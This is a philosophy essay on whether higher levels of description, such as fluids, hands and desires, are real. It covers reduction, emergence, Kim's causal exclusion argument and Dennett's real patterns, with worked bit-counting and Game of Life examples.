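# Are higher levels of description real, and can predictive accuracy decide it?

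## What does it mean to describe one thing at several levels?

The sciences describe the same things in different vocabularies. A chemist may treat a person as a mass of molecules, a physiologist as an organism, a psychologist as a mind with beliefs and wishes, and an economist as a buyer and seller. Philosophers use the term "level of description" for such a vocabulary together with its rules for how states and objects change over time. A lower level describes the same system in more detail than a higher one. Philosophers have long disputed whether higher levels describe things as real as those of microphysics, and whether accurate predictions can establish that they do.

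Minds and economies are hard cases. In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, Wallace (2024) sets up the problem with a much simpler one, a sealed box of fluid a few centimetres across. The fluid could be chlorine gas, water or molten iron.

At the interatomic level, the box contains roughly 10²⁴ atoms or molecules. Each needs three numbers for its position and three for its velocity, so a full description takes about 6 × 10²⁴ numbers. Newton's laws and the short-range forces between neighbouring atoms determine how those numbers change. At the fluid level, the box contains a continuous substance. A few smooth functions give its density, pressure, temperature and velocity at every point. The Navier-Stokes equation, the standard law of viscous flow, governs how they change.

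Wallace treats the atoms as the bottom level for the sake of the example, but they depend on the quantum mechanics of electrons and nuclei, which depends on quantum field theory. Physicists regard even their best field theory as an approximation to something deeper.

The box obviously contains atoms. The philosopher W. V. Quine proposed that anyone who accepts a theory should accept the existence of whatever it quantifies over, meaning the things that must exist for its statements to be true. The interatomic theory quantifies over atoms but not fluids, so by this rule there is no fluid in the box. But the evidence for water is about as good as evidence gets, and the theory of fluids, which is also well confirmed, does quantify over fluids.

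### Coarse-graining and supervenience

A microstate is a complete state of the system at the lower level, here one full list of positions and velocities. To get from a microstate to the fluid, imagine cutting the box into cells a thousandth of a millimetre on a side. If the fluid is water, each cell holds some thirty billion molecules. Count them and the result is the density. Average their velocities and the result is the flow. The energy of the motion left over, again averaged, gives the temperature. These averages together make up the macrostate, and an enormous number of microstates share it, since shuffling the molecules about inside a cell leaves every average alone. The rule that assigns each microstate to a macrostate and throws the remaining detail away is a coarse-graining. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, describes it as a many-to-one map, and gives the temperature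 of N particles of mass m as

T = ⅓ m⟨v²⟩ (1 ± 1/√N),

where ⟨v²⟩ is the average squared speed and the units make Boltzmann's constant equal to one. The bracket measures chance fluctuation. With a hundred particles the temperature is uncertain by ten per cent, and with 10²⁴ by one part in a trillion. A single particle has no temperature worth the name.

Levels of description are easy to define. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their collection *Levels of Explanation*, say that any coarse-graining, or choice of details to leave out, defines one, even dropping a decimal place. List (2022), in *Levels of Descriptions and Levels of Reality*, distinguishes a level of description, which is a system of concepts through which people describe the world, from a level of reality, which would be a feature of the world itself. Getting from one to the other requires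 an argument.

The microstate fixes the averages, so two boxes whose atoms matched in every respect could not differ in density or temperature. Philosophers say that the fluid supervenes on the atoms, meaning that there is no difference at the higher level without some difference at the lower. The atoms can still differ while the fluid stays the same. List represents supervenience as a function from the possible lower-level states of the world to the possible higher-level ones, where at least one lower-level state maps to each higher-level state.

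A higher-level kind often has many very different lower-level make-ups, which is called multiple realization. Chlorine gas and molten iron can both have a temperature, though they have little in common at the atomic scale. The stock example from the philosophy of mind is pain, which a human brain and an octopus brain may both produce. Multiple realization usually accompanies supervenience, but List points out that supervenience does not require it.

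### Reduction

Supervenience leaves open whether anyone could work out the fluid's behaviour from the atoms'. Reduction means doing so by deriving the laws of the higher level, at least approximately, from those of the lower. Ernest Nagel gave the classic account in the mid-twentieth century, and *Intertheory Relations in Physics*, by Palacios, describes its two requirements. First, the laws of the higher-level theory must follow logically from those of the lower-level theory plus auxiliary assumptions. Second, where the higher-level theory uses words that the lower-level theory lacks, "bridge laws" must connect the two vocabularies. Wallace's example of a bridge law for the box is that the mass of the fluid in a region is N times m if and only if the region contains N atoms, each of mass m.

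The model is attractive because deduction preserves truth. If Newton's laws, the bridge laws and the assumptions are all true, the fluid law must be true too, which explains its success. But strict deductions are scarce even in textbook cases. Palacios discusses Galileo's law that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate near the ground. Newton's theory implies that the acceleration varies with distance from the Earth's centre, so it is strictly inconsistent with Galileo's law and implies only an approximation to it. Nagel later allowed for approximations, and Kenneth Schaffner proposed that the derivation yields a corrected version of the old theory, close enough to the original to explain its success.

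Multiple realization raises a different worry. If temperature is one thing in a gas and another in a solid, there may be no single lower-level property that a bridge law can connect it to. Some philosophers conclude that Nagelian reduction fails in such cases, while others, including Jeremy Butterfield, disagree. We could still derive the higher-level law for each kind of material by using a separate bridge law for each, but that would not explain why such different materials obey the same law.

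Much of the derivation exists for the box of fluid. The mathematician David Hilbert asked for it in 1900. Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, carried it out rigorously for an idealized gas. They begin with N hard spheres of diameter ε, which obey Newton's laws and bounce off one another without losing energy. In three dimensions, they let N grow and ε shrink while keeping Nε², which sets the collision rate, fixed. In that limit, the statistical distribution of the particles' positions and velocities follows Boltzmann's equation, the basic law of the kinetic theory of gases. They then let the collision rate grow without bound and obtain equations of fluid motion, including a version of Navier-Stokes that also covers heat.

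The result concerns dilute gases, because if Nε² stays fixed while ε shrinks, the share of space that the spheres fill, which is proportional to Nε³, goes to zero. It therefore fits the chlorine far better than the water or the molten iron. The starting positions and velocities must also be random in a specified way. The theorem describes a limit in which the collision rate can grow only very slowly as the spheres shrink, more slowly than the square root of log|log ε|. For spheres a hundred-millionth as wide as their container, that quantity is less than 2, whereas a real gas at ordinary pressure would need a collision rate, in the same units, in the tens of thousands. *Some Considerations on the Fluid-Dynamical Limit of Particle Systems* (2026) adds that the route through Boltzmann's equation may be accurate only in very special physical regimes, and that it yields different Euler equations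 (the law of frictionless flow) from those derived directly from the particles. Physicists have less rigorous derivations that apply more widely. Wallace judges that there is little room left to deny that fluid physics is derivable "in the appropriate regime", which seems fair so long as that qualification is kept.

The fluid description can break down under its own equations when applied outside its regime. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations can develop a singularity in finite time, where the solution stops being smooth. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports further singularities in fluids with no outside force acting on them. Nothing comparable need happen to the atoms. As the flow concentrated into smaller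 and smaller regions, those regions would eventually hold too few atoms for an average over them to mean much, so the fluid description would stop applying before the singularity arrived.

List argues that supervenience does not guarantee that a reduction exists, even an undiscovered one. He uses a demanding sense of reduction, in which every higher-level sentence must have an equivalent in the lower-level language. If infinitely many lower-level states are possible, there are uncountably many ways to group them, but a language like English or standard formal logic has only countably many sentences. For almost all groupings, then, no lower-level sentence picks out exactly that group. "The water is turbulent" corresponds to some group of microstates, but the language of atoms may have no sentence for that group.

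The argument shows that translation is not guaranteed, but translation may still succeed in particular cases. Scientists do not choose their groupings at random, and for density and temperature the lower-level formula is short. Neil Dewar, Samuel Fletcher and Laurenz Hudetz have found conditions under which supervenience does imply reducibility. List replies that the most important of these conditions, that the two levels have a joint description, comes close to assuming the bridge laws from the start.

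### Emergence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes emergence as dependence combined with autonomy. A tornado depends at every moment on the air and dust in it, but not on any particular speck, and a meteorologist can understand tornadoes well without knowing any particle physics.

Emergence is weak when the higher-level behaviour follows in principle from the lower level, however hard the derivation. The fluid in the box is an example. But a derivation that is possible in principle may be out of reach in practice. Palacios cites the physicists Robert Laughlin and David Pines, who observed that nobody has solved the equations of ordinary quantum mechanics exactly for more than about ten particles. The physicist Philip Anderson made the general point in 1972 that being able to reduce everything to simple fundamental laws does not imply being able to start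 from those laws and reconstruct the universe.

Strong emergence is a much bolder idea than weak emergence. In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad described wholes whose characteristic properties "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from complete knowledge of their parts, whether in isolation or in other combinations. A new force in molten iron would be strongly emergent if it always appeared when enough atoms came together, but could not be calculated from the behaviour of smaller groups of atoms. The iron's properties could still supervene on its atoms, since Broad thought that lower-level features completely determine emergent ones through additional laws of nature. Supervenience alone therefore does not distinguish strong emergence from weak. Broad's view lost support soon afterwards, as quantum chemistry and molecular biology began to connect the levels he had thought separate, but it still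 has defenders, especially in debates about consciousness.

### Three separate questions

People arguing about levels often treat three questions as one: whether higher-level things exist, whether higher-level laws can be derived from lower-level ones, and whether science could do without higher-level explanations.

A complete derivation would not settle what exists. Two philosophers might accept every line of the mathematics and still disagree about whether the box contains a fluid or only atoms "arranged fluid-wise". Wallace points out that their disagreement makes no difference to anything the language of atoms can express. He doubts that it can be resolved by reading the bridge laws as identities, so that the fluid simply is all the atoms taken together. The atoms are isolated points scattered through empty space, while the fluid is a continuum, and the clearest derivations he knows identify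 the fluid with the slowly varying part of the atoms' distribution, which is not the same as their sum. A failed derivation would not show that higher-level things are unreal, either. Broad, for example, thought that emergent properties were entirely real even though they could not be derived.

A higher-level description may also be indispensable even if it can be derived from a lower-level one. Robertson and Wilson give the example of a bushfire, which a lightning strike explains at the level of weather and a changing climate explains at the level of climate. Neither explanation makes the other redundant. They report that most philosophers who work on explanation now accept that the best explanation of something need not be the most fundamental one. Somebody who derived the Navier-Stokes equation from Newton's laws would still use it to find out why a pipe is vibrating, because following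 10²⁴ atoms is impossible in practice and most of what the atoms do is irrelevant to the vibration.

A theory can also become dispensable without being derived from its successor. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. The oxygen theory accounted for the same observations without a bridge law identifying phlogiston with anything in the new theory, and chemists stopped believing in phlogiston. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes models of reduction that require deriving laws from those that require only explaining the same observations.

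Philosophers have given four main answers to the question of whether higher-level things exist. Some hold that only the lowest level is real, so the box contains only atoms. Instrumentalists about higher levels regard fluids, organisms and minds as fictions that are useful for prediction and explanation. Others follow Daniel Dennett in taking higher-level things to be real patterns in the behaviour of lower-level ones. A fourth group holds that all levels are equally real, so the fluid is as real as the atoms.

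## Is only the lowest level real?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in the blog post *Reductionism* (2008) that only the lowest level is real. He recounts a conversation with a man who said he had been a Navy gunner and insisted that relativity gives the wrong answer for the path of a shell, because things moving at that speed obey Newton's laws instead. Yudkowsky answered that relativity always gives the more accurate answer, though the calculation might take too long to be useful when firing the gun. In his view, the gunner had mistaken the convenience of Newton's equations at low speeds for a fact about how shells move.

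Yudkowsky's main example is a Boeing 747. Physicists apply the same fundamental theory to a 747 as to gold nuclei colliding in an accelerator, but they model the two differently. A computer simulating the airflow round a 747 may have nothing in its memory that represents a quark, even though the aeroplane is made of quarks. Simulating every quark would take more memory than all the world's computers had in 2008. Yudkowsky maintains that such a simulation, if anyone could run it, would predict the flight better than the aerodynamic model does. It would need no explicit entry for wings or lift, since anyone studying it could work out where the wings were.

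On this view, reality has only one level, and the others exist only in the models people build. An engineer who switches between models of metal, airflow and wings may start to feel that the aeroplane itself has several levels. Yudkowsky calls this the mind projection fallacy, the mistake of treating a feature of one's own thinking as a feature of the world.

None of this makes wings an illusion. In *Hand vs. Fingers* (2008), Yudkowsky jokingly reports that scientists have found that a hand exerts no force on the cup it holds, because the fingers, thumb and palm account for all of it. The conclusion is absurd because "hand" and "fingers, thumb and palm" refer to the same thing. *Explaining vs. Explaining Away* (2008) takes up Keats's complaint that philosophy would "unweave a rainbow" and empty the mine of its gnomes. The rainbow still exists now that science has explained it, but science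 explained the gnomes away, because there had never been any. A physicist can therefore deny that rainbows are fundamental without denying that they exist.

Yudkowsky denies that wings and lift are extra causal entities that the laws of physics would have to mention alongside particles and fields. Successful derivations like the one for dilute gases support this modest claim. But he also writes that there is "only the most basic level", which is harder to reconcile with the example of the hand. If the hand is identical to the fingers, thumb and palm, it is as real as they are, and the higher level of the map also describes the territory, in less detail.

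A hand is also easier to identify with its particles than many other things are. A 747 remains the same aeroplane when mechanics replace an engine, even though some of its particles are now different. Árnadóttir, in *Overdetermination and Elimination*, gives this persistence as a reason for distinguishing objects from their particles. The proton is a stranger case. Wallace ranks the statement that three quarks compose a proton somewhere between a forgivable simplification and "a story we tell children". Physicists identify quarks with excitations of an underlying field, roughly as one identifies a wave with a moving disturbance in water rather than with a collection of bits of water.

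Readers of Yudkowsky's post raised two further difficulties. The first is how anybody knows that there is a most basic level. One reader replied that levels are features of maps, so the territory has just one by default. That reply keeps the claim that the territory has a single level, but it means that elementary particle fields also belong to a map, which physicists expect to replace. The second difficulty is whether, if higher levels exist only in maps, the mind of a cognitive scientist exists only in the mind of a cognitive scientist. Maps are beliefs or computer models, which are higher-level things, so the argument works only if at least some higher-level things exist.

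### Atoms arranged fluid-wise

Some metaphysicians go further than Yudkowsky and deny that there are any hands. PhilPapers' *eliminative conceptions of material objects* describes mereological nihilism as the view that there are no composite objects. A nihilist thinks the box of fluid contains only atoms arranged fluid-wise, but can still use the Navier-Stokes equation to predict what they will do. Peter van Inwagen holds a milder view, that objects compose something only when their activities constitute a life. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* notes, this allows for apple trees and mountain lions but not for apples or mountains. It also allows for people, which is part of its appeal to van Inwagen.

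Eliminativism depends heavily on what "arranged" means. Trenton Merricks, who argued in 2001 that statues and baseballs do not exist, says that atoms are arranged statuewise when they have the properties and relations on which a statue made of them would supervene, if statues existed. Under this definition, no measurement could settle whether Merricks or someone who believes in statues is right. The definition also uses the concept of a statue to pick out the right atoms, so the theory is less economical than it looks. Árnadóttir compares the eliminativist to a dieter who declines a slice of cake and asks for some cake particles arranged slice-wise.

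Wallace's more damaging reply is that if fluids are fictions because the theory of fluids is not fundamental, then atoms are fictions too, since the theory of atoms is not fundamental either. No theory that experiments have confirmed is fundamental, not even the Standard Model of particle physics, so every entity in those theories would be a fiction, along with scientists, their experiments and their language. Physicists generally expect space and time to emerge from something deeper as well, and it is unclear what "arranged" could mean without them.

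A determined nihilist can accept all this and say that only the unknown bottom level exists. This position seems consistent, but it loses the appeal of the original, which kept the well-attested atoms and dropped a questionable addition. Oddly, it also implies that the detectors and laboratory notes that provide all our knowledge of the deeper levels do not exist. Wallace's reply shows that anyone who treats "not fundamental" as a sufficient reason to call something unreal must also call electrons unreal, though it does not prove that fluids exist. He suggests asking a few fluid dynamicists whether fluids really exist or are only a useful way of talking about atoms, and then asking the same question about atoms.

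### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim reached a similar conclusion by considering causation. He argued against non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental states depend entirely on physical states without being identical to them. To follow his argument, suppose that a woman wants coffee and her arm moves towards the cup. Call the desire M, the state of her brain at that moment P, and the movement of her arm B.

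1. M is not identical to P.
2. M supervenes on P.
3. B has a sufficient physical cause, namely P.
4. No event has two sufficient causes at the same time, except in cases of genuine overdetermination.
5. B is not a case of genuine overdetermination.
6. Therefore M does not cause B.

The usual support for the first premise is multiple realization. Other people, and perhaps other animals, can want a drink while their brains are in different states, so wanting a drink cannot be the same as being in this particular state.

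Because mental states supervene on the brain, the problem remains even if desires cause only other mental states and not arm movements. Suppose the woman's desire reminds her that the milk has run out. The memory supervenes on her brain too, so the desire could produce it only by changing her brain, and that change is a physical event with its own physical cause.

The third premise applies the causal closure of physics, the principle that physical events never need causes from outside physics. Árnadóttir quotes Kim's description of physics as "causally and explanatorily self-sufficient". If the laws involve chance, closure means the physical facts fix the event's probability and nothing else would change it.

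Overdetermination, the subject of the fourth and fifth premises, occurs when an effect has two independent causes, either of which would have been enough without the other. This sometimes happens, as when two baseballs hit a window at the same instant or lightning strikes a man during a fatal heart attack. But it would be an astonishing coincidence if every voluntary movement were caused this way. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes Kim's 1991 remark that treating desire and brain state as independent sufficient causes "seems absurd".

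Kim usually presented this as a choice between identifying desires with physical states and accepting that desires do nothing, rather than as an argument that desires don't exist. But he also held that a property must have causal powers to exist, so anyone who accepts the argument and rejects the identification must also deny that desires exist. Merricks applied the same reasoning to baseballs. He argued that the atoms arranged baseballwise are enough to break the window, the breakage is not overdetermined, and the ball is not identical to the atoms, so the ball does nothing. He added that baseballs would break windows if they existed, and concluded that there are none.

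### Do the desire and the brain state compete?

The quickest way to avoid the conclusion is to give up the first premise, but this does not support the view that only the lowest level is real. If the desire is the brain state, it is just as real and causes whatever the brain state causes. However, it is hard to find a physical state that matches the desire in every creature that could have it.

Few physicalists would give up the second premise, but it weakens the fourth. In the baseball and lightning cases, we could remove either cause and leave the other in place, but we could not remove the woman's desire without changing her brain. Árnadóttir, developing a point of Theodore Sider's, argues that having two causes is neither coincidental nor wasteful when one depends on the other in this way. Kim's fourth premise looks obvious for independent causes, but his argument works only if it also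 holds for dependent ones.

Kim thought that dependence made matters worse. He argued that a desire that depends entirely on a brain state can bring no causal powers that the brain state lacks, so it has no causal role. Árnadóttir accepts that the desire brings no additional powers but denies that a cause has to. Suppose that a sculptor makes a statue out of a lump of clay and throws it through a window. Many metaphysicians distinguish the statue from the lump, because the lump existed first and could survive being squashed. It would be strange to conclude that the statue had no part in breaking the window. It is more natural to say that the statue and the lump broke it by the same impact. In requiring a cause to bring additional powers, Kim simply assumes that this cannot happen. Without that requirement, the fourth premise has little support.

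The third premise also needs qualifying. The state of the woman's brain is not strictly sufficient for her arm to move, since a falling shelf could pin the arm down first. Brad Weslake, in a chapter of Robertson and Wilson's *Levels of Explanation*, notes that to guarantee a later event, a physical event may have to include everything in a whole slice of the later event's past light cone, the region from which a signal could reach it in time. One second before the arm moves, that slice is a ball 300,000 kilometres in radius, most of the way to the Moon. Like most causes in most sciences, brain states are sufficient only given the circumstances, and the desire is sufficient in that sense too. If Kim replaces the brain state with the contents of the whole ball, the new cause may exclude the brain state as well as the desire.

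### Causes as difference-makers

Other replies start from a different account of causation. Kim thought of causation as production, in which energy or momentum passes from cause to effect. According to James Woodward's interventionist theory, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, provided the intervention doesn't affect Y by a separate route. The desire seems to pass this test, because if someone persuaded the woman that the coffee was cold, she would no longer want it and her arm would stay where it is.

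A follower of Kim will object that persuading her also changed her brain. To show that the desire made the difference, one would have to vary it while holding the brain fixed, which supervenience makes impossible. Interventionists answer that this demand is misplaced. Weslake adopts the rule that a causal model may include only variables that could, in principle, be set independently to any combination of values. A desire and the brain state that necessitates it cannot be set independently, so they do not belong in the same model. There can be one model in physical terms, complete in the sense that adding desires would leave its causes just as sufficient, and another in psychological terms in which the desire causes the movement. The fourth premise then amounts to the claim that the existence of the first model rules out the second, which is far from obvious.

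This reply depends on the interventionist theory of causation. Some philosophers hold that only the physical model represents real causes, and that psychological models merely give explanations. Weslake fairly treats this as an objection to interventionism in general, but that means the reply won't persuade someone who shares Kim's view of causation. Árnadóttir's reply has the advantage of working on either view.

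Stephen Yablo proposed in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect, including what mattered and leaving out what did not. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet color was enough to make the pigeon peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, so the triangle's being red is a better candidate for the cause. Similarly, the woman would have reached for the cup even if a few of her neurons had fired slightly differently, as long as she still wanted coffee.

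Christian List and Peter Menzies made this idea precise in 2009. On their account, M makes a difference to B if, in the closest relevant possibilities, B occurs when M occurs and does not occur when M does not. The exact brain state P can fail the second condition. If P had not occurred, the brain might well have been in a slightly different state that also amounted to wanting coffee, and the arm would have moved anyway. In that case the desire makes a difference and P does not, so the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one. Whether this happens depends on how the brain works. If the smallest change in P would have stopped the arm, P would have made a difference too. Other researchers have since tried to measure how much each level contributes causally.

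A reductionist can answer that the proportional physical cause is not P but the whole class of brain states that would have moved the arm. This is reasonable, but if being in one of those states coincides with wanting coffee, the reductionist has found a physical counterpart for the desire and has not shown that the desire causes nothing. As List showed in his argument about definability, we also can't be sure that the class can be described in the language of neurons.

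### Why the argument does not stop at minds

The exclusion argument applies to more than minds. Weslake argues that physics is causally complete with respect to biology just as it is with respect to psychology, and that biology is causally complete with respect to neuroscience. If desires lose their causal role, so do genes, nerve impulses and the acid that dissolves a piece of zinc, and chemists are wrong about what causes what in almost every reaction they have studied.

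Kim tried to limit the argument's scope by distinguishing wholes from parts. A water molecule can do things that no hydrogen or oxygen atom can do alone, so in his view it has causal powers of its own. But a desire and its underlying brain state are both states of the same person, and they compete directly as causes. This distinction doesn't block Merricks's version of the argument, which compares the baseball with all of its atoms in their actual arrangement. If we compare the molecule with its atoms in the same way, the arranged atoms can do everything that the molecule can. Árnadóttir concludes that anyone persuaded by Kim ought to be persuaded by Merricks.

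Ned Block raised the further worry that if there is no lowest level, each level loses its causal powers to the one beneath it, and no level has any. Physicists do not know whether there is a lowest level, but it would be odd if the answer determined whether aspirin relieves headaches. The evidence that aspirin relieves headaches is much stronger than the evidence for the general principle that nothing dependent on a lower level can be a cause, which is a good reason to reject the principle.

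### Is physics causally closed?

A more radical response rejects the third premise. In *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts* (2020), the cosmologist George Ellis argues that physics at the lowest level is not causally complete in engineering or biology. His argument relies heavily on broken symmetry. The basic laws governing atoms do not favour any position or direction in space, but a crystal does, because its atoms sit in regular rows. The rows make possible phonons, packets of vibration that behave much like particles and influence the crystal's other properties. To calculate those properties correctly, physicists have to start from equations that already include the crystal's structure. Ellis infers that nobody could derive the crystal's behaviour from the bottom up, even in principle, because the lower-level dynamics has a symmetry that the crystal lacks. On his view,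 only the two levels together are causally complete.

Ellis makes similar claims about computers, where the algorithm determines what happens, and about organisms. A body that regulates its temperature keeps changing the conditions under which its molecules interact. He calls this downward causation and concludes that no level, including the lowest, is causally more valid than the others.

The argument from symmetry seems to conflate the laws with the state of the system. Symmetrical laws can have asymmetrical solutions. A pencil balanced on its point must fall in some direction even though gravity favours none, and tiny details of its starting position determine which. Ellis allows an exception to his conclusion, in a footnote, if the coarse-graining itself breaks the symmetry. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, discuss a magnet whose atoms all come to point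 the same way, and see nothing in it that the atoms' local interactions don't explain. Closure is the claim that the laws together with the complete physical state determine what happens next. That state includes the rows of atoms in the crystal, the transistors holding the program and the membranes of the cell. Ellis is right that the laws for a few electrons, without their surroundings, do not determine what a computer will do, but closure does not imply that they do.

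Luu and Meißner (2019), in *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective*, object to another part of his case, that organisms have purposes and physics does not. They argue that present ignorance of how organisms work is not enough to establish strong emergence.

Others side with Ellis, however. Drossel (2019), in *Strong emergence in condensed matter physics*, argues that belief in closure rests more on a metaphysical commitment than on evidence. Nancy Cartwright has argued against closure in general, and Robin Hendry has argued against it in chemistry. They have a point, because nobody has ever calculated a brain's behaviour from particle physics and checked the answer.

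Carroll and Parola explain what denying closure would involve. Quantum field theory predicts how any arrangement of the electrons, quarks and photons in a brain will evolve. If those predictions are right, everything the brain does follows from them in principle, so its behavior is weakly emergent. If consciousness is strongly emergent, the predictions must be wrong for some electrons inside heads. The theory has passed extremely precise tests, but mostly on small numbers of particles, so such a failure is conceivable.

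They also describe the form that a coherent theory of this kind would take. The next state of each particle would be a sum of three terms:

next state = own motion + interactions with other particles + σ × effect of the new variables.

The factor σ would be zero in experiments with a few particles and nonzero only in special large arrangements, such as brains. The new variables would describe facts about the whole that the states of the particles do not determine. Such a theory would have to keep the dynamics stable and conserve energy, at least to the accuracy of existing experiments. Carroll and Parola see no reason in physics to expect such a theory to hold and many reasons to doubt it. Even a σ that became nonzero in brains need not involve strong emergence. If the states of the particles determined everything in the third term, electrons would behave unexpectedly in brains only because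 the old micro theory was incomplete.

To avoid conflict with physics, some defenders of strong emergence claim that higher-level principles complement the laws of physics and do not override them, as *The problem of what exists* reports. But in a closed deterministic system, as Laplace observed, the starting conditions and the laws determine everything that happens, which leaves nothing for a further principle to determine. *Quantum Processes under Epistemic Constraints* (2026) keeps quantum theory universally valid and finds strong emergence in the unavoidable limits on what anyone can learn about a quantum system. Such limits may well be a fundamental feature of nature, but they would not give a desire any power over an arm's movement beyond what the brain has.

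### Dependence and existence

The arguments for a single level therefore strongly support the claim that higher levels depend on the lowest one. On present evidence, the complete physical state of the world determines its fluids, hands and desires too, and none of them moves particles in ways that physics leaves out. Concluding that they do not exist requires the further principle that a thing must contribute causal powers beyond those of its parts. That principle is not part of physics, and if applied consistently, it would rule out atoms as well.

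Rejecting the principle does not show which higher-level things exist. The total mass in every third cell of the box depends on the atoms just as the fluid does, yet hardly anyone would count it as a real thing. Dennett tries to explain the difference between the fluid and such an arbitrary grouping with his theory of real patterns.

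## Can predictive success make a pattern real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defined his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere enclosing every sock he had ever lost. It is as well defined as a crane's centre of gravity, which is also a mathematical point. But an engineer can use the centre of gravity to work out whether the crane will topple, while the lost sock centre is useless. Dennett left aside whether mathematical points exist and asked what makes some of them worth taking seriously in science. He was mainly interested in beliefs, which he thought resembled centres of gravity, but he worked out his answer using a much simpler example.

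### Counting bits

Dennett printed six small pictures, which he called frames, each made of ten rows of ninety black or white dots. A program filled every row with alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, so that the rows together show five black squares. Dennett calls this pattern bar code. The program also added noise, more in some frames than in others. The squares are unmistakable at 1% noise and still visible at 25%. If 25% noise means that each dot has a one-in-four chance of being the wrong colour, then at 50% each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, and nobody could tell the frame from a random one.

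Suppose someone wants to send a friend an exact copy of a frame using as few binary digits (bits) as possible. The simplest method is the bit map, which gives the colour of each dot in turn and always takes 900 bits. The alternative is to state the rule and then list the dots that break it. Identifying one dot among 900 takes ten bits, so the nine or so exceptions at 1% noise take about 90 bits. At 25% noise there are about 225 exceptions, and listing them would take 2,250 bits, far more than the bit map.

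A better code numbers all the possible sets of exceptions and sends only the number of the right one. If a fraction p of the dots is wrong, the exceptions then cost about 900 × H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

is the binary entropy. The sender also has to state the rule, which might take another forty bits.

| Noise | Exceptions listed one by one | Exceptions coded efficiently | Efficient code plus the rule |
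|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 bits | 73 bits | 113 bits |
| 10% | 900 bits | 422 bits | 462 bits |
| 25% | 2,250 bits | 730 bits | 770 bits |
| 40% | 3,600 bits | 874 bits | 914 bits |
| 50% | 4,500 bits | 900 bits | 940 bits |

At 1% noise, a description that uses the bar code pattern is far shorter than the bit map, and at 25% it is still 130 bits shorter. At 50%, the exceptions alone take as many bits as the whole frame, so the rule makes the description forty bits longer than the bit map.

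Dennett proposes that a pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". At 25% noise, the crude list is no more efficient than the bit map but the better code is, so by this standard the pattern was there before anyone thought of the better code. Dennett also imagines someone chopping a frame's 900 bits into groups of four and writing each group as a single symbol. Bar code repeats in tens, so the groups would not line up with it and a human reader would probably see only a jumble, though a creature with different senses might see the pattern at once.

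The idea comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who called a series random if the shortest program that generates it is about as long as the series. Real patterns are therefore rare. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames but fewer than 2⁸⁸¹ descriptions of 880 bits or less, so fewer than one frame in 500,000 has a description at least twenty bits shorter than the frame. Short names for the frames would not help, because a system with a name for every possible frame needs names 900 bits long.

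Some patterns are invisible in practice. Computers usually produce "random" digits with a short subroutine, as Dennett's program did to make its noise, so a long run of these digits is not random by Chaitin's definition. In a large enough version of the noisiest frame, the shortest description might well be the program that produced it, including the part that makes the bar code. Producing a short description shows that a frame has a pattern, but there is no general way to show that a frame has none, because no general method exists for finding the shortest description of a series.

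Statisticians use the same kind of sum to choose between models. Under the principle of minimum description length, they prefer the model M of the data D that makes

L(M) + L(D|M)

as small as possible. L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model and L(D|M) is the number needed to recover the data once the model is known. For bar code at 25% noise, these are 40 and 730. A more elaborate model may leave fewer exceptions, but it takes longer to state.

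Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, illustrates the trade-off with the sixteen digits 0110111001101110. He counts one bit for each digit that a model gets wrong and none for the instruction to repeat. Repeating 01 eight times takes 2 + 10 = 12 bits, repeating 01101111 twice takes 8 + 2 = 10, and copying out the whole string takes 16. Of these models, he prefers 01101111. But the string is exactly 01101110 written twice, which needs only 8 bits with no errors, so the example accidentally shows that a pattern can be present whether or not anyone has noticed it.

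### Gliders and chess players

Dennett's second example, the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, has patterns that move. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off, and advances in ticks. A cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on. Otherwise it will be off. This rule is the complete physics of the Life world, and anyone who applies it correctly can predict the grid's next state with certainty.

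Some configurations are stable. Four cells in a square never change, and three in a row alternate between horizontal and vertical. A glider is an arrangement of five cells that changes shape at each tick and returns to its original shape after four ticks, one cell further along the diagonal. An eater can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. A glider moves even though its cells do not, and within a few ticks it consists of entirely different cells.

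A glider moves one cell diagonally every four ticks, so after 4,000 ticks it will be 1,000 cells away along the diagonal. Working this out from Conway's rule would take about 100,000 updates, because the 25 or so cells in and around the glider have to be updated at every tick. The quick method is slightly risky, because laws about gliders hold only "provided nothing encroaches", and a stray block in its path would wreck the glider.

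One can build a universal computer out of gliders, eaters and similar parts. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing one would take about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across. Such a computer could play chess against itself. A viewer who didn't know this would see only flickering dots, but one who guessed it could ignore the dots, work out White's best move, and predict which stream of gliders would represent it. This would avoid calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. The prediction could fail if the program played badly or if debris drifted in and broke the machine, but for most purposes the saved calculation is well worth that risk.

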